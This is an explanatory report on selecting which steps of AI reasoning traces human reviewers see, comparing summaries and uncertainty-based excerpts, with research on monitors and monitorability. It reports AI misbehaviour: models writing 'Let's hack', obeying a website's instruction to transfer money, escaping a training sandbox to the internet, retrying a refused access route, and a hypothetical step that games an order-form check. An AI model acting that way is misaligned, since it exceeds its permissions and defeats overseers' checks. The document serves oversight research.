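# Selecting which reasoning steps of AI models to show human overseers

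## What human reviewers need from a long reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, often at great length, before it answers. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The people who review it have time to read only a small part, so a person or program has to choose what they see. A selection rule is a procedure that ranks the pieces of a trace and shows reviewers the top ones. Some rules pick places where the model was uncertain, and others pick places where its answer could still have changed. Still others use signals from inside the network or have a second model choose. Any of these rules can produce an excerpt that looks sensible, but it is harder to establish whether the excerpt contains the step that was wrong.

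### Why the trace is worth reading

Older chatbots also wrote out their working if a user told them to think step by step, but that text had to be as helpful and inoffensive as the rest of their output. Reasoning models differ, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), because their training rewards the final answer and does not punish what the model writes before it. This favours working that leads to a good answer, however it looks to a reader.

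Another reason comes from the models' architecture. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, runs through a fixed stack of layers for each fragment of text it writes. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes something down and reads it back in. A calculation with enough consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point, so the trace works as a kind of memory. The paper also stresses that the trace is an incomplete record of the computation behind it.

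OpenAI tested AI monitors, which check a model's work for signs of trouble. In almost every setting, monitors with access to the reasoning trace did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were also generally easier to monitor. This is a problem for human reviewers, who don't have time to read the long traces that contain the most evidence.

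More text does not always help a reviewer, even when the reviewer is an AI model without time pressure. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which one OpenAI model checked the records of another in a simulated security exercise. The monitor failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning trace. OpenAI's technical documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation for the result. The test also compared the full trace only with no trace, so it does not directly show how well a monitor would do with a well-chosen excerpt. Still, this single result is evidence against treating the full trace as the safe default.

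### An invented example

The following case is invented, figures included, and small enough to check by hand. A clinic needs two doses of a medicine for each of 1,200 patients. It loses 5% of doses to waste, and a vial holds 10 doses. Someone asks a model how many vials to order, and the model writes:

1. Two doses for each of 1,200 patients makes 2,400 doses.
2. Add 5% for waste: 2,520 doses.
3. At 10 doses a vial, that is 252 vials.
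4. Is there stock already? Assume none.
5. Round up? No need.
6. Check: 252 × 10 = 2,520.
7. Answer: 252 vials.

The mistake is in step 2. The clinic loses 5% of the doses it buys, so it has to order enough to have 2,400 left. That takes 2,400 / 0.95 = 2,526.3 doses, or 253 vials. If the clinic orders 252 vials, it gets 2,520 doses, loses 126, and has 2,394 left, which is six too few.

A flawed step is one that is false, does not follow from earlier steps, or shows conduct the reviewer should object to. Step 2 is flawed (whether steps 3 and 7, which inherit the mistake, also count is a question of labelling), but the mistake is hard to spot from the text. The multiplication is correct, since 2,400 × 1.05 is 2,520, and the wording contains no hedge. The check in step 6 succeeds because it tests only the division by 10, which is also correct. If the model also had little uncertainty when it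 wrote step 2, as the flat wording suggests, then the step is a confident error, which is the hardest kind of flaw to catch with rules based on signs of hesitation.

### Cutting a trace into steps

Whoever builds a review process has to decide how much of the trace counts as one step. Sentences are the smallest practical unit, but they can be too small. Splitting step 5 by sentence produces "Round up?" and "No need.", neither of which is informative alone. Paragraphs keep a question together with its answer, but each takes longer to read.

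One can also divide a trace into phases, stretches of text that each do one job. In the vial trace, steps 1 to 3 calculate, steps 4 and 5 deal with side questions, step 6 checks and step 7 gives the answer. In a long trace, a single phase might fill several pages, too much to show whole, but a list of phases makes a decent table of contents.

The size of the unit shown affects whether a reviewer can recognise a flaw. Someone who sees only "Add 5% for waste: 2,520 doses" cannot tell what the 5% is a share of. The clinic's request specifies this, but it is not part of the trace. A reviewer who sees the request alongside steps 1 and 2 can catch the mistake. A selection rule can therefore rank the right step first and still leave the reviewer unable to judge it, if the step is shown without the lines she needs.

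### The review budget

The review budget is the limit on a reviewer's work on one trace, measured in steps, words or minutes. A 20,000-word trace takes about 83 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading. That does not include time to redo a sum or look anything up. Reading forty such traces would take one person nearly 56 hours.

A reviewer with five minutes per trace can read 1,200 words, which is 6% of a 20,000-word trace. If those words come from random places and the trace contains one flawed sentence, she has roughly a 6% chance of seeing it. A rule for selecting steps is worth building only if it makes that chance much higher.

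Nobody seems to have good general figures on what human review costs. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for a banking customer-service agent (an AI system that uses tools and carries out tasks by itself). Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, against 20 to 25% for the model's own text processing. The figure is second-hand and concerns a single agent, so it should not carry much weight. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, draw on cybersecurity, a field with decades more experience of this problem. Analysts there face thousands of automated alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. People still have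 to review whatever automated systems flag, so more flags mean more work for the same staff.

How much reviewers can read also depends on the purpose of the review. A May 2026 AISI report separates three uses of oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating after something has gone wrong. An auditor may have days. Investigators may have to go through nearly everything, which can be expensive. OpenAI's review of data from its agents' unauthorised access to outside websites reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. Live monitoring allows the least time, since a reviewer may have to decide within minutes whether to stop a running system.

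### Why human review of flagged material matters now

AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) usefully explains why people review reasoning traces. It defines monitorability as the extent to which people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether that matches what they intended. Effective monitoring would detect a system that makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues a strategy nobody approved. Detection would trigger an automated safeguard or a human review.

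AISI bases its case for urgency on where agents work, naming critical national infrastructure, AI safety research and financial services as high-stakes settings. It argues that an agent that makes a mistake or oversteps could do more harm when it has more access and the stakes are higher. It also acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Reasoning traces may also be becoming less useful for monitoring models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable across AISI's pre-release tests. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what it writes. In *What affects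 chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. A year earlier, OpenAI had examined two of its large training runs and found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. The outlook has clearly worsened since then, although the two OpenAI results do not directly contradict each other, because the later study used indirect measures that Pachocki and colleagues call imperfect and also covered other causes, such as changes in architecture.

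In OpenAI's monitoring system, people come in after automated review. As NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes it, small classifiers first screen a model's internal activity and pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. The company's largest training runs and its internal coding traffic skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer model. If that model flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events before a person sees the case. In one September incident, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks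 after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Nearly all of that machinery is used to decide which activity deserves attention, rather than which lines of a flagged transcript the responder should read first. If a training run is still under way, she might have 15 minutes, enough to read 3,600 words at 240 words a minute.

### What a selection rule has to go on

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

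Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across candidates for the next token. In bits, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate. Two candidates at 50% each give 1 bit, while a split of 99% to 1% gives about 0.08. High entropy means the model is uncertain about the next token, which may be unrelated to whether the sentence is true.

The pick usually involves some chance, so the same beginning can lead to different endings. In resampling, an experimenter cuts the trace at a chosen point, restarts the model from there many times, and counts how often each answer follows. Suppose someone cuts the vial trace after step 3 and almost every new run ends at 252. Then the first three steps had already settled the answer, and whatever the model wrote afterwards was unlikely to change it.

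Activations are the numbers that the network's layers compute as it processes each token. A reviewer cannot read them directly, but a probe, which is a small classifier trained on examples, can use them to predict properties such as whether a step is wrong. OpenAI uses probes as the classifiers in its initial screening and has tuned them to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms.

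### Four things a reviewer may want

The right steps to show depend on what the reviewer is looking for, which may be a wrong step, the step that determined the answer, evidence of misconduct, or the gist.

The clinic's pharmacist is going to act on the number, so she wants to know whether 252 is correct and, if not, which step is wrong. The request and steps 1 and 2 would be enough for her.

An engineer who wants to know *why* the model arrived at 252 needs to find the step that determined the answer, which may not be a mistake. Step 2 is one candidate, since the later figures follow from it. Step 4 is another, because it assumes that the clinic has no vials in stock. That assumption is defensible, since the request did not mention stock, but if the model had assumed 20 vials, the same reasoning would have ended at 232. Conversely, a step can be wrong without affecting the answer, if the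 model corrects the error two lines later.

Evidence of misconduct, when it exists, is often blunt. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their traces. One sentence like that may be all a reviewer needs. The vial trace contains no such sentence, but suppose step 6 had read, "The order form only checks that vials times 10 equals doses, so this will pass." That sentence could be true and have no effect on the answer, which the model had already reached. Selecting steps for errors or for influence would then give no reason to pick it, although it is the line a reviewer would most want to see.

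Misconduct can also be spread across several steps. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express about an agent assigned to compile public data on medical spending. When one route into the Australian Medicare website refused it access, the agent tried another. Arora thinks a monitoring system should treat that sequence as a red flag. But a refusal and a new attempt are each routine, so a rule that scores steps one at a time could easily rank both near the bottom. The reviewer also often hopes to conclude that the trace contains no misconduct, and an excerpt without any is weak evidence about the 94% she did not read.

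Reviewers can also be shown the gist, which for the vials might be "2,400 doses plus 5% for waste, no existing stock, so 252 vials." This accurately describes what the model did, but it repeats the mistake in more fluent form, and a busy reader would probably accept it without checking. The gist is useful for deciding whether a trace deserves more time, or for telling a manager what the model was doing.

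OpenAI's tests for monitors draw somewhat similar distinctions. Its intervention tests change something in the model's environment and measure whether a monitor can tell why the behaviour changed, which is close to the engineer's question. Its process tests measure whether a monitor can tell which of several known solution paths the model took, which mostly requires getting the gist. Its outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. As OpenAI describes them, none of the three requires a monitor to point to the step where honest reasoning went wrong, so good scores would give the pharmacist little assurance.

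Suppose the review budget is two of the seven steps. The pharmacist should get steps 1 and 2, the engineer steps 2 and 4, and someone who wants the gist steps 2 and 7. In the version with the remark about the order form, a reviewer looking for misconduct needs only step 6. Step 2 appears in three of these selections, but that makes a single all-purpose excerpt look more workable than it is, because the trace is only seven lines long and its one error happens to be in the step that decides the number. A 20,000-word trace might instead have an arithmetic slip on page 3, a choice of method on page 11 that settles the result, and an aside about the grader on page 30. A reviewer with 1,200 words could give each of the four aims 300, about a page. Or she could decide beforehand which aim matters most for that trace, and accept that the excerpt will be poor for the other three.

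## Writing summaries of the reasoning

A summary can fit a whole trace into almost any review budget. A reviewer reads a 100-word summary in about 25 seconds, whether it condenses two pages or sixty. But she is no longer reading what the model wrote.

### How a summary is made

A program passes the finished trace to a language model with a prompt that sets the task and a maximum length. This summariser can be the model that wrote the trace or a second model. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) gave traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their prompt asked for fewer than 100 words, "highlighting key events and outcomes".

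An excerpt keeps the original words, so it can mislead only by omission, and a display can mark the gaps. A summary can also mislead by stating a tentative claim firmly, merging two claims, or adding one that the trace does not contain. Because a summary is continuous prose, the reader cannot tell where the summariser skipped long passages.

A 100-word summary of a 20,000-word trace must omit most of the detail, so the prompt strongly affects what reviewers see. If the prompt asks for events and outcomes, the summary is likely to omit doubts and approaches that the model tried and abandoned. A prompt written for reviewers could ask for assumptions and abandoned approaches first.

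### What OpenAI shows instead of the trace

Customers who use OpenAI's hosted models cannot make that choice. OpenAI states in its developer guide that it does not expose the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary on request, though some must verify their organisation first. The settings (auto, concise and detailed) control the summary's level of detail, but not what the summariser looks for.

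The guide's sample summary comes from a model asked for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, while the summary is 74 words long and mostly about the tone of the reply. The summary is written in the first person ("I want to keep it brief and to the point"), so a reader could easily mistake it for the trace itself. The response also includes a count of the reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, so a customer can at least tell how much text the summary replaces.

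*Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says OpenAI shows only summaries for safety reasons. OpenAI explains its reasons more fully in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to a pair of models that anyone can download and run with their traces visible. The guide tells developers not to show raw traces to end users, because the text may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. It recommends showing a summary instead, as in ChatGPT, where the summariser also blocks harmful content.

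OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says developers should filter, moderate or summarise the models' reasoning traces before showing them to users. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the traces of either model because earlier research had found that models trained directly against "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and keep misbehaving. As a result, the traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect OpenAI's safety policies.

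This is a good argument for summaries as a product feature. The developer can clean up the copy that users see and leave the original unchanged for monitors. But it also makes a summariser designed for users a poor tool for oversight, because a reviewer looking for misconduct wants to see the language that breaks the rules, and this summariser is instructed to leave it out.

Commercial secrecy may be another motive, since competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. OpenAI mentions distillation in the guide only to explain why its system drops stored reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to a different model family. Still, raw traces seem worth protecting. When Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on several kinds of trace, the raw R1 text produced the most accurate model in all but one case, ahead of summaries of the same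 traces.

Some developers have been more open. For its December 2025 study of monitoring, OpenAI compared its own models with three models from other developers that gave access to the full trace, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reviewers of such models can choose between the trace, an excerpt and a summary. The response format for gpt-oss has separate fields for the summary and the raw text, so a review tool can load both. An outside reviewer of a hosted OpenAI model never receives the steps of the trace, so she cannot make this choice or use any rule that ranks the steps.

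Sometimes a model returns an empty summary. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault that caused this in several GPT-5 models. This is only a bug report, but a review process should treat an empty summary as missing evidence, because otherwise the software may record the trace as having nothing to report.

### What summaries lose

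Bhambri and colleagues print some of their traces and summaries side by side. The questions ask which job or office a person held at the same time as another, and the model has to answer from a list of dated facts, some of them absurd.

One question concerns the politician Gilbert Collard's time in the European Parliament. R1 identified two qualifying answers, party member and general secretary, and chose the second as more specific. It also flagged two entries in the list as "possible data errors", including one listing Collard as an Anglican bishop. The summary omits this warning, which may have been the most useful line for a reviewer because it gave her a reason to check the data. The summary also includes the claim that Collard joined another party after he left the Parliament, which the trace at most implies.

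In another example, R1 went through a list of posts attributed to Thomas Wenski, an auxiliary bishop. They included President of Vietnam and head of Ukraine's security service. Anyone who read those entries would distrust the list, but the summary mentions only "Catholic bishop and Minister for Children". The summary does preserve R1's flawed inference that posts with later dates could not overlap with Wenski's time as auxiliary bishop. R1 took the dates to be when each post began, so he could have started a later post while still auxiliary bishop. The summary repeats the inference in one sentence, where a careful reader is arguably more likely to notice the flaw than in the long original.

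That flaw survived because it was the stated reason for the conclusion. A small false premise is easier to lose in a summary. For example, a summary of the invented vial trace could read, "Allowing for 5% waste, the model calculated that the clinic needs 252 vials, and it checked the result."

Every part of that sentence is defensible, but it hides the error. The model did allow for waste, and "allowing for" describes both the wrong method it used and the right one, which gives 253. The summary also omits the assumption about existing stock, and "checked the result" makes the narrow check in step 6 sound like a test of the whole calculation. The pharmacist could find the error only by redoing the sum from the clinic's original request.

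Summaries can also lose incriminating language. A summarizer might turn "Let's hack" into "the model considered another way to pass the tests", which is accurate enough but much less likely to make a reviewer look closer.

### How readers rate summaries

Bhambri and colleagues also tested how people respond to these texts. They recruited 100 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and split them into four groups of 25. All participants saw the same five questions with the model's answers, but each group saw only one kind of reasoning. The first group read raw R1 traces and the second read the summaries.

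The third group read explanations that GPT-4o-mini had written afterwards. Its prompt contained the question, the trace, the answer and a statement that the answer was correct. The fourth group read very short, rule-generated traces, each naming the type of question and then quoting the relevant fact from the list.

Participants rated what they read on scales from 1 to 5. The paper's table labels its figures as medians, but the abstract calls them averages, and values such as 3.31 look like averages.

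| Rating | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Rule-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model concluded as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
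| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Summaries scored more than a point higher than raw traces for helping readers understand the model, and took far less mental effort. This advantage is large on almost every measure, but the researchers tested only the difference between the raw and the rule-built traces for statistical significance.

In the second row, people who read summaries saw fewer gaps in the reasoning than people who read the full traces, although the summaries had left more out. One of the five summaries they read was the Collard summary, which left out the warning. They had no way to know what was missing without the original, which should worry anyone who wants to use summaries for oversight. Fluent reasoning can also persuade people of a wrong answer, but readers who cannot see the source can miss omissions even when nothing has persuaded them.

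The study measured how easy the texts were to follow and did not require participants to find mistakes. A summary could therefore score 5 on every question while leaving out the one step that mattered.

The later explanations also have problems. The one for Collard keeps R1's warning about the data but changes "possible" errors to "likely" ones. It also calls general secretary the only formal position that fits, although R1 had accepted party membership as a valid answer too. Another explanation includes a remark that the user seems satisfied with the answer, which can only be a reaction to the later prompt. Because that prompt told the model its answer was right, the model was poorly placed to report where it might have made mistakes.

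### What monitors lose when the wording changes

Tests on AI monitors give some idea of what is lost when reasoning is rewritten. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to read a trace and judge whether it shows a behaviour the user has described. They then altered the traces in two ways. Compression removed redundant reasoning but kept the answers and main logical links. Obfuscation weakened the cues that pointed to the behaviour without changing the meaning, much as a tactful summariser might.

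The monitor's score is the share of real cases it caught multiplied by the share of clean cases it correctly passed, so a monitor that gets 80% of each right scores 64 out of 100. With a narrow description, such as the leak of a particular email address, the average score over 11 kinds of behaviour fell from 69.6 to 65.5 under compression and 63.5 under obfuscation. With a broad description, such as any leak of private information, it fell from 66.8 to 60.8 under compression and 56.4 under obfuscation.

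Yan and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that their monitor is robust, but the losses were uneven. With broad descriptions, compression reduced performance by about 9 points on deception and 7.5 on privacy, but less than 1 on hallucination. One possible reason is that deception may show in a sentence or two that look redundant and get removed, while a made-up fact is often part of the argument and is kept.

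An ordinary summary would probably do more damage than the compressed traces did, because a summariser with a 100-word limit has to drop many of the logical links that those traces kept by design. But the monitor's training on full traces may have exaggerated the loss, so the figures are only a rough guide.

OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", and gave the replies to a monitor. The monitor improved more when it could read the new reasoning traces that the models wrote before replying than when it saw only the replies. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in what they tell the user, though it calls the results preliminary. A model's summary of its own trace is also addressed to a user, so it may not be forthcoming either.

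### Linking each claim to the trace

The rule-built traces in the R1 comparison quoted the evidence and got the highest ratings for clarity. Few real traces are simple enough for a rule to condense this way, but a summariser can be required to cite its evidence.

Yan and colleagues imposed a similar requirement when they prepared their training data. A separate judge model read traces with numbered lines. It had to return a verdict, a confidence level and the numbers of the lines that supported the verdict, and it could not cite the task description or the final answer. The researchers rejected outputs in the wrong format and mostly kept only high-confidence labels. The finished OwlSight monitor returns only a score, so reviewers do not get line numbers from it.

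A summariser could follow the same rule and attach line numbers to every claim. Suppose a 100-word summary makes eight claims and each cites 50 words of the trace. A reviewer could read the summary and all the cited lines, 500 words in total, in about two of the five minutes allowed. In the vial case, the phrase "allowing for 5% waste" would link to step 2, which the pharmacist could compare with the clinic's request. However, she might not open the link, because nothing in the sentence looks wrong.

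Software can check the claims before she sees them. One test is whether the cited lines support each claim, which a second model can judge from those lines alone. The other is whether the answer depends on the claim. Step 6 supports the claim that the model "checked the result", but 252 follows without it, so the second test would delete the claim and remove some false reassurance. "Allowing for 5% waste" would pass both tests, because the trace contains that step and the answer depends on it. The tests compare the summary with the trace, so they miss this error, which is in the trace itself.

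Testing for need can also remove lines that a reviewer needs. In the altered vial trace, it would delete the remark about the order form because the answer does not depend on it, but that remark is the one line a misconduct reviewer wants. For that kind of review, it is better to test only for support. Running both tests takes two model calls per claim, or 16 for a summary with eight claims, and any call can return a wrong judgement.

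Links and tests apply only to claims the summariser included. To let reviewers see the rest, a tool can make each sentence of the summary expand into a longer account of one phase, and then into the original lines. This adds no reading until someone opens a sentence, but the reviewer has to decide what to open based on the summary, and she is unlikely to open a phase that looked routine there. She could instead use the remaining 700 words of her reading limit on passages chosen at random. In a 20,000-word trace, that would give her about a 3.5% chance of reading a single flawed sentence that the summary had left out.

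## Choosing the steps where the model is uncertain

A reviewer who does not trust a summary can read some of the original steps instead, starting with those where the model was most uncertain, just as someone checking a colleague's budget might start with the line the colleague had doubts about. Whoever runs the model can log its token probabilities and rank the steps by them with almost no extra computation. But reviewers can only use this ranking to find errors in steps where the model was uncertain, and recent studies seem to disagree about how many errors that includes.

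### Four measures of uncertainty

Token entropy describes a single token. To score a whole step, researchers usually average it. If step k has n tokens with entropies H₁ to Hₙ, the score is

H(k) = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

Averaging uncertainty over a step's tokens stops long steps from scoring high just because they are long, but it can also hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a step has twelve tokens, one with 1.1 bits of uncertainty and eleven with 0.1 bits each. The average is 2.2 / 12, or about 0.18 bits, which is similar to the score of routine text. Some researchers therefore score a step by its most uncertain token.

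A second measure is the change from the previous step:

ΔH(k) = H(k−1) − H(k)

A positive value means that entropy fell and the model became more certain. A sudden spike in entropy gives a large negative value. Using the change in entropy, rather than its level, accounts for traces that are uncertain throughout.

Both of these measures count hesitation over wording. Answer entropy avoids that by looking only at where the trace ends up. An experimenter resamples from the end of step k and computes

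A(k) = −Σ q(a) log₂ q(a)

where q(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, used five runs per step. If four of the five end at 252 vials and one at 253, the answer entropy is 0.72 bits, and if all five agree it is zero. (The shares themselves, followed along the trace, are the basis of a separate family of rules.) The drawback is cost. Zhao's solutions to school arithmetic problems had about five steps and 235 tokens on average, and the extra runs brought the total to around 1,500 tokens. A trace with 500 steps would need 2,500 extra runs.

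Finally, one can prompt the model to write its confidence after each step as a percentage, such as "Step confidence: 95%". This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. But the model generates the percentage as text, so it may not match the probabilities with which the model generated the step.

### What the rule shows in the vial trace

Suppose someone logs the average entropy of each step in the vial trace. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

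| Step | Text | Average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two doses for each of 1,200 patients makes 2,400 doses. | 0.1 |
| 2 | Add 5% for waste: 2,520 doses. | 0.2 |
| 3 | At 10 doses a vial, that is 252 vials. | 0.1 |
| 4 | Is there stock already? Assume none. | 1.4 |
| 5 | Round up? No need. | 0.9 |
| 6 | Check: 252 × 10 = 2,520. | 0.1 |
| 7 | Answer: 252 vials. | 0.05 |

With a budget of two steps, the rule shows steps 4 and 5. Step 4 has high entropy because the request did not mention stock and the model could have continued in several ways. Step 5 is a passing thought. Both steps are reasonable, so the pharmacist approves an order that is six doses short. Step 2 ranks third, with only 0.1 bits more entropy than three harmless steps.

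Ranking by the rise in entropy would have caught the error, but only by luck. Step 4 has the largest rise, at 1.3 bits, followed by step 2, at 0.1. If step 1's entropy had been 0.4 bits instead of 0.1, step 2 would have dropped to fourth place, even though step 2 itself was unchanged.

Now suppose the model had been uncertain throughout step 2 between adding 5% and dividing by 0.95, so that the step's entropy averaged 1.1 bits, close to that of a coin flip. The rule would show steps 4 and 2, and a pharmacist with the request in front of her could see the mistake. The text would be the same in both cases, but here the model would have given the correct method substantial probability. A model that has learned to always add the percentage for waste will write step 2 with low entropy every time, so the rule will never show it.

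### Evidence that errors begin at uncertain steps

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for the rule in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, wrote while solving problems from American mathematics competitions, and split them into paragraphs at blank lines. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then marked each paragraph as valid or invalid, and people checked its work. A paragraph counted as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the trace from reaching the right answer.

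The researchers lined up the traces at the points where an invalid paragraph followed a valid one. Average entropy jumped at those points compared with the surrounding paragraphs. Invalid paragraphs also had higher entropy overall (p < 0.001).

They also found that over 85% of these breaks came in the first 30% of the trace, after which the model usually went on at length, reasoning coherently from its mistake. This suggests picking passages at random from the first 30%, without using entropy. A reviewer with time for 6% of a trace would then read a fifth of that stretch, and her chance of seeing where the reasoning broke would be about 17%, compared with about 6% if she picked from the whole trace. The breaks appear early partly because the longer a trace continues after an error, the earlier the error falls as a percentage of the whole. The figure also comes from one small model on one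 kind of problem. Random selection from the first 30% is still a simple baseline that any entropy rule should beat.

Zhu and colleagues also restarted failed traces from the last valid paragraph. In more than 20% of them, at least one restart reached the correct answer, so the model could have taken a better path and there was uncertainty for entropy to detect. In the rest, none of the restarts succeeded. Some of those problems may have been too hard for such a small model, but others probably involve confident errors, which the model makes whenever it reaches that point.

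The researchers use entropy to steer the model as it writes. When the first token of a new paragraph has unusually high entropy for that trace, their program tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. A false alarm wastes a little computing time here, but in an excerpt for a human reviewer, a wrongly flagged step would take the place of one she might have needed.

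Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedEvo*, come closer to the reviewer's situation. They train models to answer questions about medical images. To repair a failed answer, they keep the sound beginning and have the model rewrite the rest, so they need to know where the answer went wrong. They use entropy to pick a place to look, and an auditor, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-sol, decides whether there is an error there.

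Their formula is meant to correct for the dilution problem. Each step's score, E(k), is the average of two numbers: the mean entropy of its tokens and the 90th percentile, which only the most uncertain tenth of its tokens exceed. The rise, R(k), is E(k) minus the average score of up to three steps before it. The program rescales both to between 0 and 1 within the trace, then picks the step with the highest sum E(k) + R(k). It proposes that step and one step on either side. Including the neighboring steps is sensible because the model's uncertainty may rise slightly after a mistake, when it runs into a consequence.

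This method picks step 4 from the averages in the vial trace and proposes steps 3 to 5, so it too misses step 2. Wang and colleagues' auditor could still find the error, because it receives the question and the entire failed answer along with the proposed window, but a person who sees only the three steps could not. The trained models improved, and the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 65.57% to 69.12% on average across seven medical benchmarks. But the gain comes from the whole procedure of auditing, hints, filtering and retraining, so it is weak evidence of how often the window contains the error.

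### Why a spike on average may not help a reviewer

A graph of average entropy can show a clear spike at wrong steps even when entropy is poor at picking out individual ones. For example, suppose 60% of wrong steps and 10% of right steps exceed a certain entropy. The wrong steps would stand out in the averages. But in a trace with one wrong step and 200 right ones, that threshold would flag about 20 right steps and have a 40% chance of missing the wrong one.

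Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a signal separates wrong steps from right ones. The AUROC is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

If step 2 is the only wrong step in the vial trace, its entropy of 0.2 bits is higher than that of four of the six right steps, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. That is better than the 0.5 expected by chance, but the pharmacist with a budget of two still doesn't see the error, because the other two right steps rank above it. The AUROC averages over the whole ranking, and she sees only the top two steps.

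In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the change in entropy from one step to the next can reveal errors. They used about 2,500 solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. They excluded all later steps because the error could have affected them. They calculated entropy with five models from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53 throughout. The average change differed between right and wrong steps by at most 0.12 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that statisticians conventionally call a small effect. The results strongly support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the change at a single step is too noisy to detect errors, for this measure and dataset.

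### How often the most uncertain sentences include the first error

The test that best matches a reviewer's problem comes from Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*. They collected answers that contained mistakes and had GPT-5.6 mark the first wrong sentence in each. People checked 180 of these marks and agreed with 93.9%. They then ranked the sentences in each answer by various signals and counted how often the first wrong one was in the top 10% or 20%. A random ranking would put it there roughly 10% and 20% of the time.

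The maths and logic columns below give the range over three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The science columns cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen3.5 model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. These two models' answers were about 2,000 tokens long.

| Signal | Maths and logic, top 10% | Maths and logic, top 20% | Science, top 10% | Science, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the sentence | 10–19% | 19–41% | 15% | 28–30% |
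| Highest entropy in the sentence | 13–25% | 24–50% | 18–28% | 28–39% |
| Random perturbation | 28–40% | 46–55% | 26–29% | 42–48% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 34–45% | 50–59% | 32–36% | 43–50% |

Choosing steps by average entropy is a little better than choosing at random in most cases and no better in the worst case. Scoring a sentence by its most uncertain token instead usually helps, which fits the dilution argument. The science figures are based on 100 answers per model, so they could be off by several points.

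Wen and colleagues explain the weakness of entropy with an example from a logic puzzle about players who swap positions. The model began one sentence with "At", which had a probability of 25%, while "After" had 22% and "Now" 17%. These three words alone contribute 1.4 bits of entropy, and it makes no difference which one the model picks. Elsewhere it wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 77% and the correct word, "right", 22%. The entropy there is only about 0.8 bits. Ranking by entropy therefore puts a harmless choice of words ahead of the mistake.

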